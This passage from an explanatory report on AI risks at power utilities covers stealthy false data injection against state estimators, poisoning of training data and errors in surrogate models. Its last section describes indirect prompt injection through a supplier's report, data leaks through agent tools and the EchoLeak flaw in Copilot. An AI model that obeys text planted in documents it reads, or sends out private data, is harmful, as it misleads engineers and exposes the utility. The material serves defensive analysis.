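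In the example, an attacker who wants to shift the estimate by 1 adds 1, 1 and 2 to the three readings. The readings become 11, 11 and 22, the estimate is 11 and the residual is zero. Accurate sensors would give the same readings if x were 11, so no calculation on the three numbers alone could reveal the attack.

Now suppose the utility has protected sensor A, which still reads 10 while the others read 11 and 22. The estimate is 65 / 6, or about 10.83. The residual's length is about 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the check detects the false data.

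The alarm doesn't show which readings are false, though. It is the same size as the alarm for the drifting sensor, and sensor A again fits worst, although it is now the only accurate one. Software that discards the worst-fitting reading would drop this protected sensor and estimate 11 with a residual of zero. A utility that protects a sensor therefore also has to stop the estimator from discarding it. Small attacks can still go undetected, since readings of 10, 10.5 and 21 shift the estimate to 10.42 with a residual of 0.46, just under the threshold.

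### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker needs to know H and control enough of the readings, though a small number can be enough. On a standard test grid with 300 buses (points where lines meet) and 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter could usually shift one chosen part of the estimate by altering the readings of 10 meters.

In an extended version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) acknowledge that both conditions are hard to meet. H changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are inside guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice that something is wrong.

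Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested the attack on real control-centre software running a virtual grid of 14 substations. They tried to falsify the reading for one line with a nominal flow of 260 MW. When they altered that reading alone, the software caught any error above 30 MW. When they also altered related readings, seven in total from five substations, they could falsify the target by 150 MW without triggering a bad-data alarm. At 200 MW, the estimator failed to reach an answer. They calculated the false readings using only a linear model of the grid, although the software used a nonlinear one.

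The false readings also affected contingency analysis, the next program in line, which gave 2 warnings with accurate data and 27 with the 150 MW error. An operator might well have reconfigured a healthy grid in response.

Teixeira and colleagues assumed an attacker who already had a detailed network model. Later researchers asked whether an attacker could use past readings instead. Higgins, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information*, report that they learned a grid's layout and line properties from power flows alone. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*, object that the method also needs voltage readings. An integrated platform would normally hold both, so the dispute matters little to its owner.

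Li and colleagues also work out the minimum an attacker needs to know. In the linear model, the flow on a line multiplied by the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) gives the difference in voltage angle between its ends. These differences must add up to zero around any closed loop of lines. When the readings are line flows, the residual test in effect checks these sums, so an attacker who knows the loops and the relative reactances of their lines can avoid detection by the test. On a 118-bus test grid, 186 past snapshots were enough to recover this structure with over 99% accuracy at noise levels up to about 6%, and about 91% accuracy at 10% noise. With the nonlinear model, the team also needed to know the grid's layout, and it is still an open question whether someone could recover the loops from readings alone in that case.

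The nonlinear model also helps the defender because an attack on it generally has to fit the grid's condition at that moment. But an attacker who knows the estimated state can get past the nonlinear test too, according to the review *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026).

On an integrated platform, one stolen read-only account could give an attacker the network model, years of readings and the current estimate. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) notes that outside analytics platforms increasingly process utilities' measurements, which exposes the data in transit and in storage. The attacker would still need a way to change the readings, but may not have to enter a substation to do it. Teixeira and colleagues changed values in the software's database, and a platform's data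 store is a similar database. If the platform stores finished estimates, an attacker could change those instead and avoid the residual test.

These experiments all used simulated grids, so they don't show that anyone has done this to a working one. An attacker can also use cruder methods, such as falsifying what an operator sees. *Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* (2017) describes tests of this in an electric company's laboratory, where the operator's responses led to simulated blackouts. Stuxnet hid its sabotage at Natanz in a similar way.

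### Live false data and poisoned training data

The attacks described so far use false live data, which misleads the platform about the present. Poisoned training data misleads a model about how the equipment behaves, and the effect appears later, when every current reading may be correct. Operators have to distinguish both kinds of attack from ordinary faults and outdated records. The table uses the transformer whose oil is at 78 °C as an example.

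| Problem | Example | What might reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor fault | The thermometer drifts and reads 71 °C | Disagreement with other sensors |
| Stale record | A crew removed a cooling fan in spring, but the design file still lists it | The file's date, or a lasting gap between the twin and the readings |
| Live false data | Someone changes today's reading to 71 °C and adjusts the load readings to match | A measurement that reached the operator by another route |
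| Poisoned training data | Someone lowers the stored temperatures from past hot days, so the model learns that the transformer runs cool | Forecasts that fail on records the attacker couldn't reach |

EPRI similarly distinguishes outdated or inaccurate data, which weakens an AI system's results, from deliberate poisoning, which can have severe consequences. False data in a live feed stops doing harm once someone restores the feed and recalculates, but a poisoned model stays wrong until engineers find the bad records and retrain it.

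Live false data can also turn into training data. The historian stores today's altered reading, and if nobody corrects it, next month's retraining includes it. An attacker who has left the network may then still be influencing the forecasts. (A model can also be wrong when its data is sound, and text hidden in documents can mislead a language model. Those problems have different remedies.)

### Two experiments from 2026

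*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) considers an attacker who has past SCADA records but no grid model. The attacker trains a neural network on the records and uses it to replace the readings on their way to the control centre. The study tested three such networks on grids of 14 and 118 buses, using the nonlinear model. The standard residual test caught between 1% and 5% of the attacks, about the rate at which it flags normal data by mistake.

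Machine-learning detectors did little better. A neural network trained to recognise the older a = Hc attacks was almost perfect on those but caught none of the new ones. Three general-purpose anomaly detectors flagged at most 6% of the attacks and about 5% of normal data.

The attacks were detectable because the false readings agreed with each other too well. Real sensors have random errors, and a neural network that learns to reproduce typical readings smooths most of them away. On the 118-bus grid, the usual measure of the residual had a median of 355 for normal data and medians of 8 to 16 for the attacks. The standard test flags only residuals that are too large. When the researchers also flagged residuals that were too small, they caught 89% to 99% of the attacks, with false alarms on about 4% of normal snapshots.

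This improvement takes little extra work, since control centres already calculate the residual, but it may not last. Detection fell to between 70% and 88% when the sensors' errors did not follow the usual bell curve or were correlated, as they may be in practice. The researchers also left out attackers who know about the new test and adapt to it. If an estimator runs every minute, a 4% false alarm rate means about 58 false alarms a day, so staff would need a way to tell which alarms are real. The attack is also difficult, because replacing the whole set of readings on the larger grid means controlling 591 of them, while the older attack needs only a few.

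In *BALLAST* (2026), Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues poisoned the training data of a digital twin, using a simulation of SWaT, a water treatment testbed. Their system keeps changing the network addresses of plant equipment to confuse intruders, and the twin blocks any change it predicts would push a tank level or the water's acidity outside safe limits. The attacker could alter up to 10% of the historian records used for retraining. An attack succeeded if the poisoned twin approved a change that took the plant outside those limits.

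The attack succeeded 78.5% of the time without a defence and 12.1% with one. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the decimals imply some averaging. Neither figure is very precise, but the difference is large.

The defence checks the sensor readings against conservation of mass, which an attacker cannot change by feeding in false data, as they can with the digital twin. If 2.5 cubic metres of water an hour flow into a tank and 1.8 flow out, the tank must gain 0.7 cubic metres an hour. If the level readings show no change, the mismatch of 0.7 exceeds the tolerance of 0.35 and sets off an alarm. If the twin's predictions match the readings during such a mismatch, the system reports that someone has altered the readings and that the twin has learned to treat them as normal. If the readings are consistent with conservation of mass but suddenly differ from the twin's predictions, the system flags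 a possible problem with the twin.

"Suddenly" here means within an hour. The system treats a gap that opens over weeks as wear and refers it to maintenance. This is sensible because most slow gaps probably are wear, but a patient attacker could exploit it by widening the gap slowly. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues also acknowledge that their check doesn't cover someone who alters the sensor readings and the command logs together so that the water volumes still balance.

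### One dataset behind several screens

At a utility without an integrated platform, a false temperature in one database may not spread. The control room sees the reading from SCADA, the maintenance department has its own inspection notes, and the planners use a model last updated months earlier. Keeping these sources separate is inefficient, but people notice when they disagree.

Suppose the digital twin, the forecasting model and the planning simulation all use the platform's data store, where someone has changed a transformer temperature from 78 °C to 71 °C. The altered reading matches the value the twin expects. The forecasting model starts from the lower figure and predicts that the transformer will stay cool through the afternoon. The planning simulation uses that forecast and finds room for more load on the transformer. The operator sees three reassuring results that all depend on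 the same altered reading.

If three independent checks each miss a problem one time in 20, all three miss it one time in 8,000. If they share the data that contains the error, they may all miss it one time in 20. Real checks fall somewhere in between, but a utility will overestimate its protection if it counts the number of screens rather than the number of separate data sources behind them.

An error in the readings can also spread to the engineering records. Estimation software sometimes detects an apparent error in its map of the grid, such as a switch that has opened without being reported, and corrects the map. *False Analog Data Injection Attack Towards Topology Errors* (Zhou, Cisneros-Saldana and Xie, 2018) showed on a 14-bus test grid that false readings can trigger such a correction even when the map is right. In a conventional control centre, the false correction might affect only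 the current estimate. A platform that copies it into its digital twin and planning models would pass the false map on to engineers who never saw the false readings.

T&D World's *7 AI Threats Utilities and Co-ops Are Not Ready For* describes a scenario in which tampered map data leads an AI model to recommend the wrong switching sequence to operators, who have no sign that anything is wrong. The article gives no actual case of this.

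### How well the defences hold up

Protecting sensors works, but it can take many more of them than the three-sensor example suggests. One was enough there because there was only one unknown. To rule out every attack of the form a = Hc, the protected sensors must be able to determine the whole state by themselves, so there must be at least as many of them as there are unknowns. The larger grid in the experiment by Liu, Wu and Liu has 235 unknowns and 591 readings, so its owner would have to protect at least 235 readings, or about 40%.

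Few utilities will do that soon, so they have to choose which readings to protect first. Teixeira and colleagues calculated, for each reading, how many others an attacker would have to alter to falsify it without detection. About a third of the readings could be falsified with only three or four alterations in total, while some could not be falsified without detection at all. Protecting the easy targets first seems the best use of a limited budget. Adding sensors raised the number of alterations needed, but the vulnerable readings could still, in principle, be falsified.

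An independent measurement has to reach the operator by a route the attacker doesn't control. A technician who reads the dial on the transformer and phones the control room provides one. A second sensor that reports through the same substation computer mostly doesn't, because whoever controls that computer controls both readings. Values filled in by software aren't independent measurements either. Stewart and colleagues mention proposals to use generative AI to improve state estimation where measurements are missing. This may well improve the estimates, but if the AI calculates the missing values from existing readings, those values will carry any error in the readings and cannot expose it.

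Physical consistency checks did well in the water experiment. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that loop checks were also effective on test grids of 14 to 118 buses. But Holmes, Moshin and colleagues (2026), in *HySecTwin*, point out that a slowly drifting false reading may never break a fixed rule, so their digital twin also adds up weak signs, such as a small pressure change together with a network delay. On a laboratory testbed, this detected attacks up to 21.5% faster than fixed rules alone.

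False readings that are consistent with the physics can pass any such check. State estimation is itself a physical consistency check, and an attack of the form a = Hc passes it in this way. Adding another check helps mainly because the attacker must then falsify more readings together. It helps most when it uses data the attacker cannot reach, such as readings from a flow meter on a separate network.

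Provenance records help detect tampering after the measurement. They show which device produced each value, when, and what has changed it since. If the substation computer adds a digital signature to the 78 °C reading, nobody can change it to 71 °C in the platform's store without invalidating the signature, even if the new value fits the physics. The time stamps also expose stale records. EPRI wants this tracking to run from the vendor to the end user, and T&D World recommends cryptographic records from the sensor to the AI. But a signature only proves that the value hasn't changed since the device signed it. An intruder who controls the substation computer can make it sign false readings, and many older devices can't sign anything.

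The best protection against poisoned training data may be a held-back validation set. The utility sets aside records that people have verified, stores them where the platform cannot write, and deploys a retrained model only if it predicts them well. A random sample from the historian on the day of retraining would be a poor substitute, because an attacker who altered 10% of the records has probably altered about 10% of the sample too, and the model would score well for reproducing the false values. The validation set also needs to include rare conditions, because data from a mild year won't reveal poisoning that affects only forecasts for very hot days.

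It is hard to say how any of these defences would perform at a working utility. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh (2026), in *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research*, found too few datasets from real industrial operations and no standard benchmark, which makes AI-based defences difficult to validate. A 99% detection rate on a test grid is a reason to try the method on a utility's own data, with alarms initially going to an engineer instead of the control room.

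## Errors in simulations and forecasts, and how operators respond

A platform can give bad advice even when its data is sound, because its models are simplified copies of the plant, built for the conditions engineers expect. Errors appear when the plant changes, when conditions become unusual, or when a fast model gives a physically impossible answer. The harm from an error then depends largely on the operators in the control room.

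### When the plant changes and the model doesn't

The digital twin in the transformer example calculates that the oil should be at 71 °C. Suppose engineers calibrated the twin eight years ago, when the radiators were clean. Dust has since collected on them, and the oil now reaches 75 °C under the same load and weather. Engineers call this gradual loss of accuracy model drift. The twin shows a four-degree anomaly every day, and the staff learn to ignore it.

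Refitting a transformer's digital twin to recent readings every month will improve its forecasts, but the twin will also absorb the effects of a slowly failing fan. Its predictions will keep matching the readings, so no discrepancy will prompt a technician's visit. An operator could keep two copies of the twin, one refitted regularly for better forecasts and one frozen at the last inspection to show how much the transformer has changed since then.

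Forecasting models become less accurate when customers change. Stewart and colleagues point out that a data centre's demand depends on its computing work, so it doesn't follow the weather and the time of day as ordinary demand does. A model trained before the data centre opened will get the area's load wrong. The utility should notice within days, because it can compare each forecast with the actual load, but errors in a model that predicts transformer failures could take years to show up, because few transformers fail.

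A twin has one advantage over an ordinary simulator. Liu and David (2025) note in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* that when a simulator's information is missing or out of date, the twin can collect new measurements from the physical system. This works only for conditions that occur often or that staff can safely create. Staff can't safely overload a working transformer, for example, to check the twin's predictions about overloads.

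### Learning from simulated faults

Real faults are scarce, so developers often train models on simulated ones. Stewart and colleagues give a margin of around 10% for simulation inaccuracies, based on a 2015 conference paper, with Stewart as lead author, about connecting solar panels to the grid. The margin is a rough guide to how far a grid simulation can be from reality, and it doesn't measure the error of any current AI model.

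Even so, a 10% error can hide an overload. If a simulation puts 93 MW on a line rated at 100 MW, the line looks safe, but if the true flow is 10% higher, it is 102.3 MW and the line is overloaded. An AI model that copied the simulation perfectly would make the same mistake, and a real one adds its own error.

Simulations often leave out unusual cases, as well as problems such as noise and sensor delays. Adding random failures to the training data doesn't reliably fill these gaps. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on grids of 30 to 118 buses and tested them on an unseen grid of 500. Adding random outages helped one kind but sometimes made the other two worse, possibly because some of the generated cases were physically impossible. Varying the electrical properties of the lines worked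 better and cut one model's error by up to 54.6%. Models trained on several small grids still performed worse than those trained on the large grid itself.

### A test of fast power-flow models

Surrogate models are attractive because they are fast. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2025), in *Enhancing Nuclear Reactor Core Simulation through Data-Based Surrogate Models*, report calculations up to 1,000 times faster. They aim to improve a system that the reactor company Framatome developed to help operators adjust a plant's output as wind and solar power vary.

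Developers want to speed up a grid calculation called AC optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand and keeps voltages and line flows within their limits. A conventional solver adjusts its answer repeatedly until it satisfies the physical equations. A surrogate model usually produces an answer in one pass, and often nothing forces that answer to satisfy the equations.

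Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026), in *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, tested GridSFM, which Microsoft had recently released. They ran 500 scenarios on each of two synthetic grids, the 2,000-bus Texas grid and a 500-bus South Carolina grid. They tested the model as released and after further training on solved examples from the same grid. The costs and mismatches below are medians.

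| Grid and model | Cost error | Largest power mismatch at any bus | Cases with an overload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas, as released | 5.36% | 648 MW | 100% |
| Texas, 100 examples | 0.44% | 89 MW | 24.1% |
| Texas, 1,000 examples | 1.36% | 56 MW | 17.9% |
| South Carolina, as released | 46.0% | 325 MW | 100% |
| South Carolina, 1,000 examples | 1.08% | 56 MW | 100% |
| Conventional solver (Ipopt), both grids | Reference | Under 0.001 MW | 0% |

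With 100 examples from the Texas grid, the model came within 0.44% of the correct cost, but almost a quarter of its answers overloaded a line or transformer. In half the cases, the power entering and leaving at least one bus differed by more than 89 MW. These amounts must be equal, so the grid could never be in the predicted state.

For Texas, the version with the lowest cost error had more overloads than the version trained on 1,000 examples, so a utility that chose between them by cost error would have picked the less safe of the two. For South Carolina, even the best-trained version overloaded 32 lines or transformers in a typical case. All versions stayed within the limits on voltage and generator output.

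The predictions were more useful as a starting point for the conventional solver. After the model was trained on 1,000 examples, its predictions made the solver 1.55 times as fast on South Carolina and 1.12 times as fast on Texas, though the Texas gain could have been due to chance. A long-established linear approximation did about as well, at 1.48 and 1.17 times. The released model's predictions slowed the solver on South Carolina to about a quarter of its normal speed.

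Tests on two synthetic grids are limited evidence about surrogates in general, and some surrogates do better on narrower tasks. *Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning*, a 2026 paper on power flow after outages, reports that its model caught 98% of voltage violations, or all but one in 50, on grids of up to 300 buses, even with three components out at once. *Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate* (2026) describes two models of a local distribution grid whose largest voltage errors were about 0.4 and 1 volt. The models allowed a handful of violations, all slight.

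A surrogate's answer can also depend on how the grid is written down. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, changed details such as the numbering of the buses or the reference point for angles, without changing the physical problem. All 17 model set-ups they tested gave different answers after at least six of the 13 kinds of change. Fifteen of these were untrained, so their results show what the designs allow more than how finished products behave. The other two, including GridSFM, were released models. This matters for an integrated platform because it combines records from departments that may number the same equipment differently.

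### Small average errors, large worst ones

*Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (Kim, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) reports on four neural models trained on a 2,224-bus model of the British grid. One, gridfm-graphkit, had a typical voltage error below 1%. Its average power mismatch was about 9 MVA (a unit that counts both active and reactive power), but the largest mismatch at any bus in any scenario was about 2,000 MVA, more than the output of a large nuclear reactor. A correction that pulled predictions towards the patterns in past solutions reduced the average mismatch to about 5 MVA and the largest to about 500 MVA.

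A short calculation shows how a tiny voltage error can have such an effect. The current on a line is roughly the voltage difference between its ends divided by the line's reactance. Engineers express these quantities as multiples of reference values. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, give the example of a line with a reactance of 0.0002:

current error ≈ voltage error / reactance = 0.01 / 0.0002 = 50

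A 1% voltage error therefore becomes a current error of 50 times the reference value. On a line with a reactance of 0.1, the current error would be only 0.1 times that value. If the predicted voltages at both ends are 1% too high, the difference between them hardly changes, but if one is 1% too high and the other 1% too low, the current error is twice what it would be if only one were wrong.

Averaging can also hide a bad result. *GridSFM* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, averages limit violations over all elements of a grid, including those within their limits. This makes grids of different sizes comparable. But if one line out of 3,000 is 30% over its rating and the rest are within theirs, the average violation is 0.01%, even though the overloaded line may trip.

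Reactor models have a similar problem with rare failures. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate model trained on simulations of one accident, a total loss of component cooling water at a South Korean reactor design. The surrogate predicts pressures, temperatures and water levels over 72 hours, using each prediction as an input to the next. On 1,100 new scenarios it usually followed the full simulation closely, with a median R² of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. In 3.8% of scenarios R² was below zero, so a flat line at the scenario's average would have been closer.

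The surrogate's average error grew from 0.16% of a quantity's range to 8.3% over the 72 hours. It also underpredicted rising quantities at most time steps, which is dangerous when the quantity is a core temperature. And it requires as inputs the times when pumps will stop and operators will act, which nobody knows in advance during a real accident. Jeong and colleagues recommend it for screening scenarios offline and advise against using it for real-time decisions or for setting safety margins.

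### What validation can show

A load forecast that is off by 0.5% on 99 days out of 100 and by 30% on the hottest day has an average error of 0.795%. A vendor could truthfully advertise this as under 1%, but the utility most needs an accurate forecast on that hottest day. A useful test therefore reports errors separately for heat waves, storms and outages, and includes the worst case as well as the average.

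Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, then by a common rule its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Jeong and colleagues built a screen that accepts a prediction only if it stays close to the training data, and sends the rest to the full simulation. The screen accepted about 37% of scenarios, including 202 in one run, and none of those 202 had an R² below zero. By the same rule, up to about 1.5% of accepted predictions could still fail in this way. Showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, drawn from the conditions the plant will meet.

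About 9% of the predictions that passed the screen still failed, if failure means exceeding at least one of the team's engineering limits on errors in core temperature. The screen also sends most of the work back to the slow simulation, which reduces the time saved.

Mathematical verification can cover cases that testing missed, because it calculates a ceiling on a neural network's error for every possible input within a stated range. In 5,000 test cases on a 57-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues found that one network exceeded a generator's limit by at most 0.10 times the reference value. The verified ceiling was 68.89 times that value. The true worst case lies between the two figures, and the ceiling is probably far too high because the method is cautious and ran under a time limit. A second network, which they trained to keep the ceiling low, had a worse maximum in testing (0.30) but a much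 lower ceiling (0.73).

The method also proved that the second network never overloads a line on that grid, as long as every load stays between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. The proof doesn't cover a day when demand reaches 105%, or a grid that has changed since the engineers modelled it. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, a 2026 paper on outage screening, offers a guarantee with a similar limit, since it covers only the outages the utility has chosen to monitor.

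Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose in *AI Sandboxes* that a claim about deployment should be no stronger than its weakest necessary piece of evidence. A digital twin is good for replaying events and tracking how equipment ages, but in their view it cannot by itself show that deployment is safe. Stewart and colleagues recommend simulation followed by gradual field trials, and a warning whenever live data leaves the range the model was trained on. With that warning, an operator would at least know when the test results no longer apply.

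### One real alarm in a hundred

Even an accurate detector can be hard to use when faults are rare. Take 1,000,000 readings, of which 100 come from real faults. A detector that catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal readings gives:

true alarms = 99% × 100 = 99

false alarms = 1% × 999,900 = 9,999

share of alarms that are real = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

About 99 of every 100 alarms from this detector are false, even though a vendor could call it 99% accurate. If each sensor reports every four seconds, 46 sensors produce about a million readings a day, and the control room would get about seven false alarms a minute. Real software groups repeated alarms from one sensor, so operators would see fewer alarms, but a high proportion could still be false.

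Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more faults, because even a perfect catch rate adds only one true alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms and 99 true ones, so an operator would have good reason to look at each. Adding a second detector could lower the rate to this level if it used separate data. If false alarms stay frequent, people answer alarms more slowly or not at all.

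### The August 2003 blackout

Operators can also trust an alarm system that has stopped working, as they did before the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A joint US-Canadian task force investigated and found no sign of a deliberate attack. The software was conventional, but an AI platform could also leave operators unaware of which information is missing.

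The Midwest grid coordinator, MISO, normally ran its state estimator every five minutes. Shortly after noon, the estimator stopped giving a good solution because its model didn't reflect that a line had gone out of service. An analyst switched off the automatic runs, fixed the problem and forgot to switch them back on. A colleague noticed at about 2:40 p.m., but by then the model was missing another line outage, and the estimator failed again. It wasn't fully working until 4:04 p.m.

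Meanwhile, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled at 2:14 p.m. because of a programming error. The operators received no notice of this, and with no new alarms, their screens looked the same as on a quiet afternoon. When the computer staff learned that servers had failed, they restarted them but didn't check with the control room whether the alarms were working again.

Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of the region's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down. The first was carrying only about 44% of its rated load, so a program that compared flows with ratings would have classified it as safe. Neighbouring operators phoned FirstEnergy about trouble on its lines, but its staff saw no alarms and discounted the calls. The staff took more than an hour to understand that their own system had failed.

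Another major line tripped just before 4:06 p.m., and the failures spread across the region within minutes. The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line tripped would have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had the authority to cut demand but didn't know they needed to.

### Relying on the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, as FirstEnergy's operators did, or to follow a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it.

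In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task. All the students had accurate instruments, and some also had a computer aid that pointed out events. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had never had an aid.

Results from students performing a flight task may not apply to trained grid operators. The closest laboratory work uses a simulated life-support system in which participants diagnose and repair faults, much as a process operator would. Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch reported in 2012 that automated aids improved participants' performance on this task and reduced their workload. But some participants followed wrong diagnoses, either without checking the relevant readings or after looking at readings that contradicted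 the diagnosis. Requiring operators to open the raw data before approving a recommendation would therefore prevent only some of these errors.

In the same experiments, participants who had used the most automated aid had more trouble when they had to return to manual work, a sign of skill loss. Evidence from working professionals comes mainly from other fields. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014 and found that their hand-flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. In a 2025 study of Polish endoscopy centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other factors may have caused part of the fall.

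Control-room staff would probably lose diagnostic skills first, because those are the skills an AI assistant replaces. Newer staff may never acquire them. Stewart and colleagues worry that as the grid becomes too complex for people to follow unaided, AI may condition staff not to understand the system it depends on. A utility can slow the loss of skills with regular manual practice, including fallback drills.

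Training helps somewhat. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey let some participants experience failures of the aid during training. These participants checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, but still didn't check everything. A utility could do the same cheaply by including some wrong recommendations in simulator sessions.

The evidence that explanations help is weaker. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people were more likely to accept an AI's answers, right or wrong, when it explained them. The participants judged reviews and answered exam questions, so the result may not apply to engineers. An explanation is probably most useful when the operator can check it quickly. An operator who reads "Oil seven degrees above expected, north fan drawing no current" can go and inspect that fan, whereas "87% confidence" doesn't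 identify anything to inspect.

### The case for assistance

These problems need weighing against how badly operators cope without software to help them. In 1994, operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or about one every two and a half seconds, which is too fast for anyone to work out what is wrong with a plant. Software that traced 200 of those alarms to one blocked valve could have been very valuable, even if it was sometimes wrong.

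Utilities are starting to use AI for this kind of sorting. Stewart and colleagues describe a pilot at California's grid operator, where an assistant picks out the important parts of outage reports and matches them with weather and SCADA data. Staff otherwise read the reports by hand, often under time pressure. Stewart and colleagues also cite Entergy Louisiana, whose AI uses smart-meter data to find transformers close to failure and has reportedly prevented 536 outages. That number is hard to verify, but replacing a transformer a little early usually does limited harm.

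Manzey's experiments suggest that a good aid usually improves performance but can make it worse when the aid is wrong. Whether an aid is worth using depends on how often it fails and how bad the consequences are. An aid that sorts alarms probably is, as long as the operator can still open the full list. An aid that recommends which line to disconnect is harder to justify, because the harm from one wrong answer could outweigh the time saved over a year.

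An AI assistant might have helped FirstEnergy in 2003 if it had used measurements from neighbouring grids. If it had relied on FirstEnergy's failed alarm server, it would also have given no warning, or reported that all was well. A platform should therefore show when each of its data sources last updated and raise its own alarm when one stops updating.

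## Language models and agents with access to plant data and tools

Unlike forecasting and surrogate models, which take in numbers and produce numbers, a large language model works with text. It can read a supplier's report, answer a question in plain English and write requests to other programs, which makes it an obvious front end for an integrated platform. But anyone who can add a sentence to the platform's documents may be able to change what the model does, a weakness that a load forecast doesn't have.

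### From a question to a tool call

A language model generates text in small pieces, each a likely continuation of all the text before it, which is called the context. The context usually contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and passages the platform has retrieved, ideally after checking the user's permissions.

The model can summarise the March log if it is in the context, but may hallucinate an answer if the log is missing. For example, if the thermometer was offline at 2 p.m. and the historian has no oil temperature for that time, the model might write 76 °C because the oil is usually about that warm in the afternoon.

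Retrieval reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it, and a model can also misread what it retrieves. *PowerBench* (September 2026), a benchmark for AI agents on power-system data, found that several leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about multiple devices. In many of the failures, the model had retrieved the evidence it needed. A safer design therefore uses ordinary software to copy figures directly from the database to the screen, and uses the model only to explain them.

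An agent can also use tools. The software around the model gives it a list of programs it may request and the inputs each one needs. If an engineer asks whether the hot transformer can be out of service on Thursday, the work might go like this:

1. The model writes a request, in a fixed format, for the past week's oil temperatures. The surrounding software queries the historian and adds the readings to the context.
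2. The model requests a power-flow study with the transformer disconnected. The software runs the study and returns the load on each line.
3. The model requests a draft work order for Thursday, and the software creates one in the maintenance system.
4. The model writes a reply to the engineer.

At each step the model only produces text, and ordinary software either runs or refuses any request in that text. An operator can set limits in that software that apply no matter what the model writes.

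Some agents also keep notes between sessions. EPRI's Raphson, the grid-study assistant, stores notes on particular assets and on which solutions worked, then reuses them in later studies. This avoids repeated work, but a false note could affect studies months later. EPRI's design checks new notes for contradictions with old ones, which would catch a false note only if a correct one is already stored.

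### A note in a supplier's report

A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, whereas a power-flow program reads a load from a fixed field and can only treat it as a number. Developers can label the parts of the text and train the model to give some of them more weight. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review, concludes that current models still don't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, and that this training reduces the risk of confusing them but doesn't remove it.

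Suppose a supplier services the transformer's cooling fans and sends the utility a report. The last page has a note telling the supplier's office staff to use Fahrenheit and leave out minor findings in customer summaries. When the utility's engineer asks the assistant to summarise the visit, the model treats the note as an instruction to itself. It replies that both fans are running and the oil is at 172 °F. The engineer will notice the odd unit, but probably not that the summary omits a worn bearing on the north fan, which the supplier had classed as minor.

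The supplier meant no harm, but if somebody had planted the note to mislead the assistant, it would be an indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the attacker never uses the assistant. The text arrives in a document that an employee has good reason to ask about. Emails, web pages and comments on work orders can also carry it.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An integrated platform holds private data by design, and it is exposed to untrusted text once it takes in suppliers' documents. It could send data out through an email tool, or through a web link with the stolen data written into its address. An agent with write access is dangerous even if it can't send data out, because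 an attacker who wants to cancel an inspection doesn't need to receive any data.

Attackers can steal data this way only if the platform holds private data, reads outside material such as suppliers' reports, and can send data out. Removing any one of these is enough to stop them. The platform can't do without its private data, and few utilities could do without suppliers' reports, so it is usually easiest to block the platform from sending data out.

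EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real case of this combination in a widely used product. Copilot is an office assistant that can search an employee's emails, files and chats. Security researchers at Aim Labs named the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could extract company data by sending one crafted email, without the recipient clicking on anything.

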